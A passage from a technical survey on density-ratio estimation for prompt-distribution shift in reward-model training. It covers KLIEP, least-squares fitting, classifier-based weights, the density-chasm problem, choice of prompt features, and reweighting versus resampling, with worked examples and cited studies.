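where each φ_l is a Gaussian kernel centred on one deployment prompt and the coefficients α_l can't be negative. They use at most 100 kernels and put them on deployment prompts because the ratio is largest where deployment prompts are common.

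Multiplying ŵ(x) by p(x) gives an estimate of q(x). KLIEP makes this estimate as close as possible to the real q(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ ŵp) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] − E_q[log ŵ(x)].

Only the second term depends on the coefficients, so the procedure maximizes the average of log ŵ over the deployment prompts. It also requires ŵ to average 1 over the collected prompts, because otherwise it could increase the objective without limit by making every weight larger. Any local optimum of this problem is also the best solution. To choose the kernel width, a developer sets aside some deployment prompts and picks the width with the highest average log ŵ on them. Deployment prompts are usually plentiful, so setting some aside has little effect on the fit.

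The typical failure occurs when users send prompts unlike anything in the dataset. Suppose that 20% of deployment prompts are legal questions, that the dataset has none, and that only kernels centred on legal questions have non-negligible values at those prompts. These kernels are nearly zero at every collected prompt, so their coefficients can grow very large before the constraint limits them. The optimality conditions imply that these kernels supply at least 20% of the total weight. All of that weight goes to collected prompts that are not legal questions, mostly the few nearest to legal questions, while the weights still average exactly 1.

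### Least-squares fitting

Kanamori and colleagues fit the same kind of function by minimizing the squared error of the ratio, averaged over the collection distribution:

½E_p[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²] = ½E_p[ŵ(x)²] − E_p[ŵ(x) w(x)] + ½E_p[w(x)²].

The last term doesn't depend on ŵ. In the middle term, p(x) cancels against the denominator of w(x), which turns it into E_q[ŵ(x)]. What remains is

½E_p[ŵ(x)²] − E_q[ŵ(x)],

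and a developer can estimate both averages from the two samples without knowing the true ratio. In matrix form this is ½αᵀHα − hᵀα. Each entry of H is the average product of two kernels over the collected prompts, and each entry of h is the average of one kernel over the deployment prompts.

Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting, or uLSIF, adds a penalty of strength λ on large coefficients. The solution is then

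α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h,

with any negative coefficients set to zero. The computer only has to solve one system of linear equations, and the cross-validation score that results from leaving out one example at a time also has an exact formula. In Kanamori and colleagues' experiments, uLSIF was about as accurate as the best existing method and faster than its competitors.

The penalty affects rare prompts most. In the chat-and-coding example, H has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and h is (0.4, 0.6). With λ = 0, the weights are 0.44 for chat and 6 for coding. With λ = 0.1, the chat weight falls only to 0.40, while the coding weight falls to 3. The average weight is now 0.66, and rescaling the weights to average 1 would still leave coding with less than half of the total weight, when it should have 60%. The choice of λ is therefore important in the very cases where a developer wants weights.

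Estimation fails in a more basic way where the dataset has no prompts. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that the least-squares problem still has a solution there, but the solution is an extrapolation and cannot be checked against the data.

*Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) showed that the existing direct methods are special cases of fitting a model of the ratio and measuring its error with a Bregman divergence. Bregman divergences are a family of error measures that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

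### Turning a classifier into weights

A developer can also train a classifier to predict whether a prompt came from the collected data or from deployment. Any network that outputs a probability will do. Mix the two samples, and let c(x) be the probability that a prompt x in the mixture came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

c(x) = n_q q(x) / [n_q q(x) + n_p p(x)].

Dividing by 1 − c(x) = n_p p(x) / [n_q q(x) + n_p p(x)] gives the odds

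c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = n_q q(x) / [n_p p(x)],

and rearranging gives the density ratio:

w(x) = (n_p/n_q) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

The factor n_p/n_q corrects for the different sample sizes. With 10,000 collected and 50,000 deployment prompts, a prompt that is equally common in both distributions has c = 5/6 and odds of 5, and multiplying by 1/5 gives it a weight of 1.

The weight is very sensitive to errors in c when c is close to 1. With equal sample sizes, an error that moves c from 0.5 to 0.505 only raises the weight from 1 to 1.02, but one that moves c from 0.99 to 0.995 raises it from 99 to 199, which roughly doubles the influence of that preference pair on the reward model.

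Classification accuracy doesn't reveal such errors, because it depends only on whether c is above or below 0.5. The classifier also needs to be calibrated, meaning that 99% of the prompts that receive c = 0.99 really come from deployment. If only 95% do, the correct weight is 19, but the classifier gives 99, which is about five times too large even though its accuracy is unchanged. In their survey, Chen and colleagues likewise accept a classifier's score as a value of the ratio only if it passes separate calibration checks.

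Calibration matters most for scores near 1, where the weights are largest, but it is also hardest to check there. If a held-out set has 200 prompts that the classifier scores at about 0.99, about two of them should come from the collected data if the score is right, and about one if the true probability is 0.995. These counts are too small to distinguish between the two probabilities, which correspond to weights of 99 and 199.

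A highly accurate classifier raises a different problem, because it means the two prompt distributions barely overlap. With equal sample sizes, the best possible accuracy is 1 − overlap/2, where the overlap is the sum over all prompts of the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The overlap is 0.5 in the chat-and-coding example, so the best classifier is right 75% of the time. If a classifier reaches 99% on held-out prompts, the overlap is at most 2%. In that case, 99% of the collected prompts might have weights of 0.01. Since the average weight must be 1, the remaining 1% would have an average weight of about 99 and account for 99% of the total, so most of the dataset would contribute almost nothing. An accuracy near 50% suggests that the two sets are similar in the features the classifier uses, so those features give little reason for weighting.

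Sugiyama and colleagues compared these methods on nine regression and classification datasets with 7 to 21 input dimensions. They artificially shifted the inputs, trained a model on 100 weighted examples and repeated the experiment 100 times. The table gives the test error relative to training without weights, which is set to 1.00. It doesn't include uLSIF, which appeared later.

| Source of the weights | Average error | Range over the nine datasets |
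|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.86–1.12 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.01 |
| Logistic-regression classifier | 1.06 | 0.92–1.30 |
| Two separate density estimates | 1.07 | 0.87–1.22 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 1 | 1.20 | 0.87–1.95 |

The inventors of KLIEP compared six sets of weights. Three were worse on average than no weights, and the best lowered the error by only 6%. With 100 training examples, the results were noisy, so the ranking is weak evidence about which method would suit a large preference dataset. The comparison is better evidence that tuning matters as much as the method, since kernel mean matching ranged from slightly helpful to clearly harmful depending on one setting. The classifier's performance varied across datasets, but it has practical advantages for text because developers already have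 good tools for training and calibrating classifiers on embeddings.

### The density chasm

When two sets of prompts are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate the density ratio very poorly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*.

It arises because the training loss barely changes once the classifier is confident. If the classifier gives a collected prompt a probability of e^(−10), or about 0.00005, of coming from deployment, the logistic loss on that prompt is also about 0.00005. If the correct probability is e^(−20), correcting the error lowers the loss by less than 0.00005, even though it changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000.

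Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two one-dimensional Gaussians centred on the same point, one a million times narrower than the other. Their classifier had a single parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, and they used a grid search to find the best fit. The estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, so neither a misspecified model nor faulty optimization could have caused the error. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. Other common loss functions had the same problem.

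In their experiments, the failure appeared once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For prompts, the relevant divergence is KL(q ‖ p), the average of log w(x) over deployment prompts. It is only 0.75 nats in the chat-and-coding example, so counting categories is safe there. But the divergence can easily reach 20 nats for full texts, since two distributions over 500-token prompts need to differ by only 0.04 nats per token.

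Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, showed that density-ratio estimation can fail even when two distributions are only a short distance apart in one dimension. They trained a classifier on two narrow Gaussians centred on −1 and 1. It separated them easily but failed completely to estimate the ratio. They also cite Kato and Teshima, who found that ratio estimators built from deep networks are especially prone to overfitting in this situation.

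### Intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to break a large ratio into smaller ones. They construct a chain of intermediate distributions m₁, …, m_K between deployment and collection, and use the identity

q(x)/p(x) = [q(x)/m₁(x)] · [m₁(x)/m₂(x)] · … · [m_K(x)/p(x)].

Neighbouring distributions are similar enough to be hard for a classifier to tell apart, so it can estimate each factor well. The product of the factors is the density ratio. The method is called telescoping because the intermediate terms cancel.

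Each sample from an intermediate distribution is a blend of two examples, one drawn at random from each of the two original distributions. For continuous data such as embeddings, the blend is a weighted sum of the two vectors, with the weight shifting gradually from one to the other across the intermediate distributions. For discrete data, it takes some variables from one example and the rest from the other. Applied directly to text, this would splice together pieces of unrelated prompts, so the method probably suits embeddings better.

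In their tests on the two concentric Gaussians, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. It also remained accurate at 80 nats with correlated Gaussian variables in 320 dimensions, and it worked at about 35 nats on a discrete problem made from grids of handwritten characters.

However, the method trains each classifier on samples from two neighbouring distributions, then applies it to prompts from every distribution in the chain. For example, the weight of a collected prompt includes the factor q(x)/m₁(x), which a classifier learned from samples near the deployment end. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but found no harm from it in their experiments. They suggested that sharing most of the network between the classifiers might help them generalize.

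Srivastava and colleagues, who include Rhodes and Gutmann, later found a case where it does cause harm. They placed three intermediate distributions between their Gaussians at −1 and 1 and trained four classifiers. Each classifier gave accurate ratios on the distribution it had trained on, but on samples from the two ends, both the individual ratios and their product were wrong. The classifiers were themselves subject to a form of covariate shift.

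Their alternative trains a single classifier to distinguish the collection distribution, the deployment distribution and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. If the classifier's raw scores for deployment and collection are h_q(x) and h_p(x), the log ratio is h_q(x) − h_p(x). The estimate is valid wherever any of the distributions has samples, so the mismatch disappears. For the two narrow Gaussians, adding just one broad auxiliary distribution that covered both gave a much better estimate. For text, a large and varied public collection of prompts might serve as the auxiliary distribution.

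Another proposed remedy passes both samples through an invertible network into a common feature space. Kimura and Hino say this brings the distributions closer together. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it can't, because an invertible map leaves the density ratio unchanged at every point, and the method performed poorly in their experiments. A map that discards information can bring the distributions closer, but then the ratio describes only the features that remain.

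Work on intermediate distributions has since moved from chains with a fixed number of steps to continuous paths. If p_t changes smoothly from p at t = 0 to q at t = 1, then

log w(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂/∂t) log p_t(x) dt.

A neural network learns the integrand, known as the time score, and a numerical method adds up its values along the path. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) identifies the many network evaluations this requires as the main source of computation, and replaces the integral with a short weighted sum. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) addresses the choice of path, which affects how stable the estimates are. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) computes the time score from the velocity at which samples move along the path. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) applies telescoping to fitting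 statistical models, using a chain in which each distribution lies within the region covered by the one before, to avoid the mismatch between training and use. Chen and colleagues note that in all staged methods, every intermediate ratio still adds its own error to the result.

Better estimates across a chasm would have limited benefit for prompt weighting. At 20 nats, the average log weight of a deployment prompt corresponds to a weight of e^20, or about 485 million. A dataset of 100,000 preference pairs is unlikely to contain more than a handful of prompts with weights that large, and telescoping does not add any. A developer who finds a chasm would do better to compare coarser features, use a ratio with an upper limit (the relative density ratio discussed later), or collect new preferences.

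### A procedure for prompts

It makes sense to start with categories, because the result is easy to inspect and the counts immediately show which kinds of prompt the dataset lacks. If prompts within the categories still differ noticeably between the two sets, a classifier on embeddings is a reasonable next step:

1. Prepare both samples in the same way. If the deployment logs include system instructions and the dataset doesn't, the classifier can separate them by format alone. A prompt with five preference pairs should count five times, since each pair enters the loss.
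2. Train a regularized classifier with the logistic loss, and score each collected prompt with a version that did not train on any copy of it. A classifier that has memorized the collected prompts will give them weights near zero.
3. Calibrate the probabilities on further held-out prompts from both samples.
4. Convert the probabilities to weights with the formula above, using the sample sizes from the classifier's training set.

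Developers should choose the settings that best predict held-out prompts, as measured by the classifier's logistic loss or KLIEP's average log ŵ. The usual method of trying several settings and keeping the one that gives the best reward model is circular, as Sugiyama and colleagues point out, because comparing the reward models fairly requires weighted cross-validation, which uses the weights being chosen. If a small labelled target set is available, developers can also test the reward model on it directly.

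The finished weights should average 1 over the collected prompts, because

E_p[w(x)] = Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1.

With 1,000 pairs and the correct weights for chat and coding, the average has a standard error of about 0.05, so some deviation from 1 is normal. An average of 0.6 would mean that the probabilities are badly calibrated or that as much as 40% of deployment traffic consists of prompts that could never appear in the dataset. Dividing all the weights by 0.6 would bring the average to 1 but hide the problem. The check is uninformative for KLIEP, which satisfies it by construction. Kernel mean matching can constrain the average only loosely, since the tolerance that Huang and colleagues used would allow anything from 0.1 to 1.9 with 100 examples. When every collected prompt could also occur in deployment, the average of 1/w(x) over the deployment prompts should be 1 too, and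 checking this helps catch weights that are too small.

Weights can average 1 and still be wrong, so a developer should also check balance, meaning that the weighted share of each category matches its share in deployment. Suppose an underconfident classifier gives coding prompts a weight of 3 and chat prompts 0.78. The average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, but coding makes up only 30% of the weighted data, compared with 60% of deployment traffic. This check works best on categories that were not used in the fit. Prompt length, language and number of turns are easy to measure and often differ between datasets. A stricter check is to train a new classifier to distinguish the weighted collected prompts from the deployment prompts. If it does clearly better than chance on held-out prompts, the weights have not fully corrected the difference between the two sets.

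Individual weights can be wrong even when the weighted averages match. One coding prompt with an enormous weight, for example, could bring the coding share to exactly 60%. It therefore helps to read the fifty or so prompts with the largest weights. They should look like requests that users make often but the dataset rarely contains. If they are truncated text, pasted error messages or near-copies of one another, the classifier has probably learned a quirk of how the two samples were assembled.

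## Which features of a prompt the ratio should use

Whether a classifier learns such quirks depends on which features of the prompts it receives. Comparing whole prompts as strings won't work, because people rarely type exactly the same prompt twice. Almost every collected prompt would have a deployment count of zero, and therefore a weight of zero. Practical methods replace x with a summary φ(x), such as a topic or an embedding, and estimate the density ratio of the summary:

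w_φ(x) = q(φ(x)) / p(φ(x)).

The choice of φ often matters more than the choice of estimator. A detailed summary of the prompt can produce extreme weights, while a coarse one can miss the prompt shift the weights were supposed to correct.

### How a summary changes the weights

Call all the prompts that share one value of φ a cell. The average true weight of the collected prompts in cell k is

E_p[w | φ = k] = Σ_{x in k} [p(x)/p(k)] · [q(x)/p(x)] = Σ_{x in k} q(x)/p(k) = q(k)/p(k).

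So w_φ = E_p[w | φ], which means that using a summary replaces each prompt's weight with the average weight in its cell. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

E_p[w_φ²] ≤ E_p[w²].

The gap between the two sides is the average variance of w within cells. The same argument applies whenever one summary merges the cells of another, so a coarser summary never gives weights with a larger second moment. A smaller second moment is useful because n weighted pairs carry about as much information as n/E_p[w²] equally weighted pairs, a number called the effective sample size.

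Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, proved the same inequality for linear projections of numerical features. Their proof also shows how much a developer gains by dropping a feature. Suppose φ keeps the features u and drops the features v. For each value of u, the second moment of the full ratio contains the factor

E_p[(q(v | u)/p(v | u))² | u].

This factor is 1 if v has the same distribution in both sets once u is fixed, and larger than 1 otherwise. The benefit of dropping a feature can therefore be large if the feature shifts a lot, but there is none if it doesn't shift. These results assume true ratios, and estimating the weights adds further error.

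### When a summary is sufficient

Weighting by w_φ gives an average loss of Σ_k q(k) · E_p[loss | k], and the average loss in deployment is Σ_k q(k) · E_q[loss | k]. The two are equal if, in every cell that deployment prompts reach,

E_p[loss | φ = k] = E_q[loss | φ = k].

Among prompts with the same summary, the average loss must be the same in collection and deployment. This holds if those prompts have the same distribution in both sets, or if their distributions differ but their expected loss is the same. The summary therefore needs only the features that both shift and affect the loss.

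If the condition fails, the weighted loss differs from the deployment loss by

−E_p[Cov_p(w, loss | φ)].

For example, the weighted loss is too low if the prompts that should get more weight than their cell's average also have higher losses. Wang and Rudin bound the size of this error by the product of two factors, one measuring how much the two distributions still differ once the summary is fixed and the other how much the loss still varies. In their setting, the predictor and the weights both use only the summary, whereas a reward model takes the whole prompt as input and only the importance weights depend on φ.

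The condition is about the reward model's loss, not human preference. People may want the same answer whether or not a question contains typing errors, but a reward model that handles misspelled questions poorly will have a higher loss on them. The loss also changes during training. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so any summary satisfies the condition. The same summary may fail once the model has learned to handle only easy questions. For weighted training to work, the condition has to hold for all the parameter settings that training compares.

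### Too much detail and too little

Suppose every prompt is a mathematics question. In the collected data, 80% are easy and 20% are hard. In deployment, 30% are easy and 70% are hard. The collected prompts come from paid writers, who type carefully 90% of the time, while deployment users type carefully only 40% of the time. Typing style is unrelated to difficulty and has no effect on the loss, which averages 0.4 on easy questions and 0.8 on hard ones. The true average loss in deployment is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68.

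| Summary | Largest weight | Effective size of 1,000 pairs | Estimated deployment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| Typing style | 6 | 265 | 0.48 |
| Difficulty | 3.5 | 390 | 0.68 |
| Difficulty and typing style | 21 | 103 | 0.68 |

Topic weights change nothing here, since both sets contain only mathematics. They would still pass the checks from the previous section, because they average 1 and match the topic shares exactly.

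If the ratio uses typing style as well as difficulty, the expected estimate stays at 0.68 but the effective sample size falls from 390 to 103. Hard questions typed casually make up 2% of the collected data but receive 42% of the total weight. A classifier trained to separate the two sets will tend to use typing style, because style predicts which set a prompt came from. Prompt length and templates cause the same problem when they differ between the sets but don't affect the loss.

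Correcting for only some of the features that shifted can also give a worse estimate than no correction. In the earlier example, the prompts shift from 90% chat and 10% coding to 40% chat and 60% coding. Suppose the coding prompts are almost all homework in the dataset but mostly professional work in deployment. If the average loss is 0.5 on chat, 0.4 on homework and 0.8 on professional code, the deployment loss is about 0.68. The unweighted estimate is 0.49, and weighting by topic lowers it to 0.44 because it gives more weight to homework, which has the lowest loss.

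### Categories, n-grams, embeddings and hidden layers

Topic and task categories are the easiest summary to understand, and their weights stay moderate as long as no important category is very rare in the collected data. However, they don't capture variation within a category. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a preference dataset about sports in general, whose users may each care about different sports. A single "sports" category would give all those questions the same weight. A developer can add difficulty, language or number of turns, but has to measure them the same way in both sets of prompts.

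Hashed word n-grams record more detail with little computation. The developer counts the words and short word sequences in each prompt, then uses a hash function to assign the counts to a fixed number of slots, say 10,000. These counts are good for detecting changes in vocabulary, including changes within a topic that no one made a category for. They also record greetings, punctuation habits and the wording of templates. They can miss differences in difficulty, since an easy and a hard mathematics question may both begin with "Find the smallest integer such that" and share most of their other words. As Chen and colleagues note, ratios computed on short segments retain only short-range order, and much of a question's difficulty can lie in how its parts fit together.

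Frozen text embeddings place prompts with similar meanings near one another, even if they share few words. Zhang and colleagues use them to model how preferences between AI systems vary with the prompt, because treating each distinct text as its own category would be infeasible. But an embedding usually has several hundred dimensions, which aren't chosen for their effect on a reward model's loss, and it may also encode language, tone and format. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates prompt ratios with a classifier on embeddings, gives typical sizes of 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions and warns that the estimated ratio can become highly unbalanced when the shift is large.

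The reward model's own hidden layer is a more targeted choice, because it is trained to predict preferences. In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at the end of the prompt doesn't depend on the response, so a developer can compute it for deployment prompts that nobody has answered. Since this hidden state changes during training, the developer would first train a reward model without importance weights and then freeze that model.

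However, the hidden layer depends on what mattered in the collected data. If coding prompts were too rare for the model to learn that they need different answers from chat prompts, it may represent the two similarly, and the ratio won't reflect the shift that causes the errors. Categories or general-purpose embeddings are safer for finding kinds of prompts that the reward model hasn't learned to distinguish.

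### Searching for a low-dimensional summary

Statisticians have also tried to learn the summary from data. In *Low-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation for Covariate Shift Correction*, Stojanov, Gong and colleagues (2019) observe that ratios estimated on high-dimensional features can have enough variance to make predictions worse. Their method finds a low-dimensional representation that accounts for which features are relevant to the label, then computes the ratio on that representation alone.

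Wang and Rudin search for a projection, often onto a single dimension, that gives a low weighted loss without reducing the effective sample size too much. Their first simulation has 12 features, but the label depends on only two of them, mostly on the absolute value of the second. The other ten are nuisance features, negative 90% of the time in the training set and positive 90% of the time in the test set. Each nuisance feature multiplies the second moment of the full ratio by about 8.1, so the ten together multiply it by more than a billion.

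The predictors were linear, and therefore misspecified, so importance weighting could help in principle. With 100 training examples, ordinary training and weighting on all 12 features both had an average error of 0.26. Projecting the features to one dimension before weighting halved the error to 0.13. With 200 examples, the projection depended almost entirely on the second feature.

Wang and Rudin then changed the training data so that the first feature always had the same size as the second, though its sign could differ. The two remained independent in the test data. Weighting on either feature alone did not remove the dependence between them in training, so the two looked equally useful. The search mixed them in nearly equal parts, and with 200 examples the error rose from 0.14 to 0.22. More data of this kind would not have revealed the mistake, because it came from bias in the weighted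 loss that guided the search.

On real datasets, the projection helped in some cases but not others. One of the more encouraging cases was a classifier for depression among people aged 18 to 24, trained on survey data from all ages. Projection helped most when labels were scarce, and its advantage had shrunk by the time there were 1,500 labelled examples. This fits the theory, because more data reduces variance but not bias. The experiments used linear predictors on tables of numbers, but preference datasets are also short of labels for the prompts that matter most.

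Another kind of search looks for the directions in which the two sets differ most. CRAN's *Distribution Comparison Through Density Ratio Estimation* (2026), the manual for an R package, describes one called "hetero-distributional subspace search". This makes sense if the goal is to recover the full ratio from fewer dimensions. For training a reward model, however, the chosen directions give a small effective sample size by construction, a serious drawback that Wang and Rudin point out for an earlier method of this type. In the mathematics example, the search would favour typing style and difficulty together, because it has no way to detect that style is irrelevant.

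Sometimes a ratio on one number computed from the prompt is enough. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* combines all the features into an index v = θᵀx and replaces the ratio on x with the ratio on v, which avoids a difficult estimation problem in many dimensions. For a finished reward model, the analogous index is the expected loss on each prompt, m(x) = E[loss | x]. Prompts with the same m(x) have the same expected loss by definition, so this summary always satisfies the condition under pure prompt shift. Using only the old labels, a developer could train a small model to predict held-out loss from the prompt and compare its predictions on the two sets. This works only for evaluating one fixed reward model, because further training changes the loss. The predictions will also be least reliable for the kinds of prompts that are rare in the old data.

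### Embedding-based ratios on preference data

Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, tested density ratios on preference data from Chatbot Arena that shifted over time. They wanted to know how well a score trained on AI judges' labels would predict later human preferences. They had 2,816 early comparisons with human labels, 3,590 from a middle period with AI labels, and 1,499 later ones whose human labels they hid until they had fixed the analysis. The features included embeddings of both prompts and responses, so the ratios covered response shift as well as prompt shift.

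Their method predicts the human labels in the later period, then corrects the predictions using weighted errors from the earlier data. For the part that uses human labels, the remaining bias is the average product of the error in the predicted labels and the error in the density ratio. A good prediction can therefore compensate for a poor choice of φ, and vice versa.

Shi and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Their method estimated an AUC of 0.848, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.814 to 0.881. Without the corrections, the estimate would have been about 0.797. When they revealed the human labels, two versions of the trained score had AUCs of 0.810 and 0.812. They take this as support for their conclusion that the score remains useful, but caution that the estimate measures something slightly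 different. It describes an ideal score based on unlimited AI labels, whereas the revealed figures describe scores trained on a finite sample. Even so, the uncorrected estimate was closer to the revealed figures, so the experiment gives little evidence that the embedding-based weights improved accuracy.

The same method did better on census records, where Shi and colleagues created the shift by sampling people according to age. The corrections raised the estimated AUC from 0.707 to 0.866, and the revealed value was 0.855. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but correcting a shift in one known feature is probably much easier than correcting an unknown mixture of changes in text.

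Their simulations show how quickly separability reduces the effective sample size. Each example had 20 features, and the classifier that estimated the ratio received only the three that determined the shift, in the correct mathematical form. It separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Even this modest separation reduced the effective sample size to between 52% and 72% of the actual one. If a classifier on raw prompt embeddings reaches an AUC of 0.95, a developer should therefore find out which features it is using.

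### A procedure for choosing the summary

A developer can do most of the work with the old labels and unlabelled deployment prompts:

1. Prepare both samples in the same way, as for any classifier, but keep differences that the reward model will see in deployment and that might affect its loss.
2. List features that might matter, including difficulty, and measure how much each one shifts between the two sets.
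3. Train a reward model without weights and check which of these features predict its loss on held-out collected pairs. Start with the features that both shift and predict loss.
4. Add one feature at a time and recompute the weighted held-out loss and the effective sample size. In the mathematics example, adding difficulty to topic raises the estimated loss from 0.48 to 0.68, which justifies the smaller effective sample size. Adding typing style then changes only the sample size, so it should be left out.
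5. Repeat the third and fourth steps on the weighted reward model, whose errors may depend on different features.

This procedure can only find problems with features that the developer has measured. Testing for problems with unmeasured features requires a labelled target set, meaning preference pairs whose prompts are a random sample of deployment traffic. The responses should come from the same process as the old ones, and comparable annotators should label them under the same guidelines. Otherwise a difference in loss could come from the new responses or annotators. The comparison must also use old pairs that the model was not trained on, because a model's loss on its training data is usually too low.

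The developer then compares the average loss on old and new pairs within each cell. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.6 and old pairs are plentiful, detecting a difference of 0.1 with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 280 new pairs per cell, or 2,800 for ten equally common cells. Testing many cells also requires a stricter threshold, since at the 5% level about one in twenty would fail by chance. Averaging the differences over all cells, weighted by deployment share, takes only about 280 new pairs in total. This average estimates the overall bias directly but can miss errors that cancel between cells. Embeddings have no natural cells, so the developer can group prompts by estimated weight instead.

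*Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) develops more general permutation tests, which can check whether the ratio between two labelled datasets depends only on the inputs, as covariate shift requires. Such a test would be stricter than necessary when applied to a summary, because it checks for any change in the labels given the summary, while weighting only needs the average loss to match.

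If a cell fails, the developer should read its old and new prompts side by side and look for a feature that would split the cell, such as difficulty. Having the current annotators relabel a sample of the old pairs also helps. If the loss on those pairs changes noticeably, the judgements have changed, and a finer summary won't fix that.

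## Applying the weights: reweighting, resampling and large networks

Once each prompt has a weight w(x), a developer can apply it by reweighting or resampling. Reweighting shows the network every pair equally often and multiplies the loss on each by w(x). Resampling leaves the loss unchanged and draws pairs with probability proportional to w(x), so a pair with a weight of 6 comes up six times as often as a pair with a weight of 1. Both methods update the network in the same direction on average, but they differ in how noisy each training step is and in how many of the collected pairs they use. In a large network that trains for long enough, the weights can stop having any effect.

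### Gradient noise

Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes how the loss on a small batch of pairs changes with each parameter (the gradient) and then takes a step that lowers it. Suppose for simplicity that each batch is a single pair with gradient g. Reweighting draws the pair from the collected data and uses w(x)·g, which averages E_p[w g] = E_q[g]. Resampling in effect draws the pair from deployment and uses g, which also averages E_q[g]. But the average squared gradients differ:

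reweighting: E_p[w² g²] = E_q[w g²]

resampling: E_q[g²]

*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) derives this difference for two groups with the same proportions as the chat-and-coding example, 90% and 10% in the data and 40% and 60% in the population of interest. If gradients are about equally large on chat and coding pairs, the average squared gradient is 3.78 times as large under reweighting as under resampling. Reweighting is less noisy only when squared gradients on chat pairs average more than about 13.5 times those on coding pairs.

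Noise of this kind can push training away from a good solution. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a single parameter θ has two local minima, one at −1 that suits the first group and a better one at +1 that suits the second. Their stability conditions imply that training with resampling can settle at +1 if the learning rate is at most 2. With reweighting, the limit at +1 is 2/w, or 0.33 for a weight w of 6, while the limit at −1, where the weight is 0.44, is 4.5. They ran both methods with a learning rate of 0.5. The resampled run stayed near +1. The reweighted run started closer to +1, at 1.1, but ended up at −1 within a few steps, because each pair from the second group moves θ by three times its distance from +1, leaving it twice as far away on the other side.

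These examples use plain gradient descent with one pair per step. Reward models train on larger batches, which average out much of the noise, and usually use optimizers that shrink the steps when gradients are large. The examples still give a good reason to lower the learning rate, or at least to watch for instability, when some weights are large, but they don't show that resampling is always better. Resampling also adds no information, since the coding preferences still come from the same 100 pairs.

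### Repeated and discarded pairs

Some ways of resampling waste data. A developer with 1,000 collected pairs, 900 chat and 100 coding, could draw 1,000 pairs with replacement and train on the resulting list. The developer could instead keep each pair with probability w(x)/6, but this would discard about 93% of the chat pairs while keeping all the coding pairs.

| Method | Distinct pairs used | Equally weighted pairs with the same precision |
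|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 1,000 | 265 |
| One fixed draw of 1,000 with replacement | about 423 | about 209 |
| Thinning | about 167 | about 167 |

The fixed draw does worse than reweighting because it adds its own random variation to that of the data. Drawing new pairs at every step removes this disadvantage over many epochs (passes through the data), since every pair eventually comes up. But a single epoch of 1,000 draws still leaves out more than half of the pairs.

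Resampling also repeats pairs with large weights. A pair with a weight of 99 comes up about 99 times in an epoch that is nominally one pass, which gives a large network ample opportunity to memorize it. Reweighting concentrates the same total push into one large step. Both are undesirable, and both result from the large weight.

### Batches and prompts with several pairs

Training code often divides the weighted loss of a batch by the total weight in that batch, which keeps the steps similar in size. The division weakens the correction when batches are small, and with one pair per batch the weight cancels. In the chat-and-coding example, coding should have 60% of the influence on training, but it gets an average of 18% with two pairs per batch, 41% with eight and 58% with 64. The same bias appears when several processors share a large batch and each divides by the total weight of its own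 part.

Dividing by the number of pairs avoids the bias, provided that the weights average 1 over the whole dataset. The steps then vary more, because some batches contain many coding pairs and others none. A developer can avoid both problems by fixing the composition of each batch. For example, a batch of 64 with 38 coding pairs and 26 chat pairs comes close to the deployment shares, so the loss needs no weights.

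Weights based on prompt counts also need adjusting when some prompts have more preference pairs than others. Suppose a dataset has 900 chat prompts with one pair each and 100 coding prompts with five pairs each, and the target share for coding is 60%. Coding makes up 10% of the prompts but 36% of the pairs. The prompt-level weight for coding is 6, and applying the prompt-level weights to every pair's loss would give coding 88% of the total weight. The correct pair-level weights are 1.68 for coding and 0.62 for chat. Equivalently, each prompt-level weight can be divided by the number of pairs for that prompt.

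Five pairs on one prompt also carry less information than five pairs on different prompts, because a single error in how a reward model represents the prompt may make it misrank all five. Effective sample sizes that count pairs are therefore too high when prompts have several pairs each.

### Importance resampling for language data

The best-known use of density ratios to choose language data comes from pretraining. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, wanted to pick documents from a huge raw collection so that the selection resembled a small target set. Their method, DSIR, works on the hashed word counts described in the previous section:

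1. List the words and two-word sequences in each text, and hash them into 10,000 buckets. Let z_j be the number that fall in bucket j.
2. Estimate how often each bucket occurs in the target texts, γ_q[j], and in the raw texts, γ_p[j].
3. Score each raw text by its log weight, log w(x) = Σ_j z_j · log(γ_q[j]/γ_p[j]).
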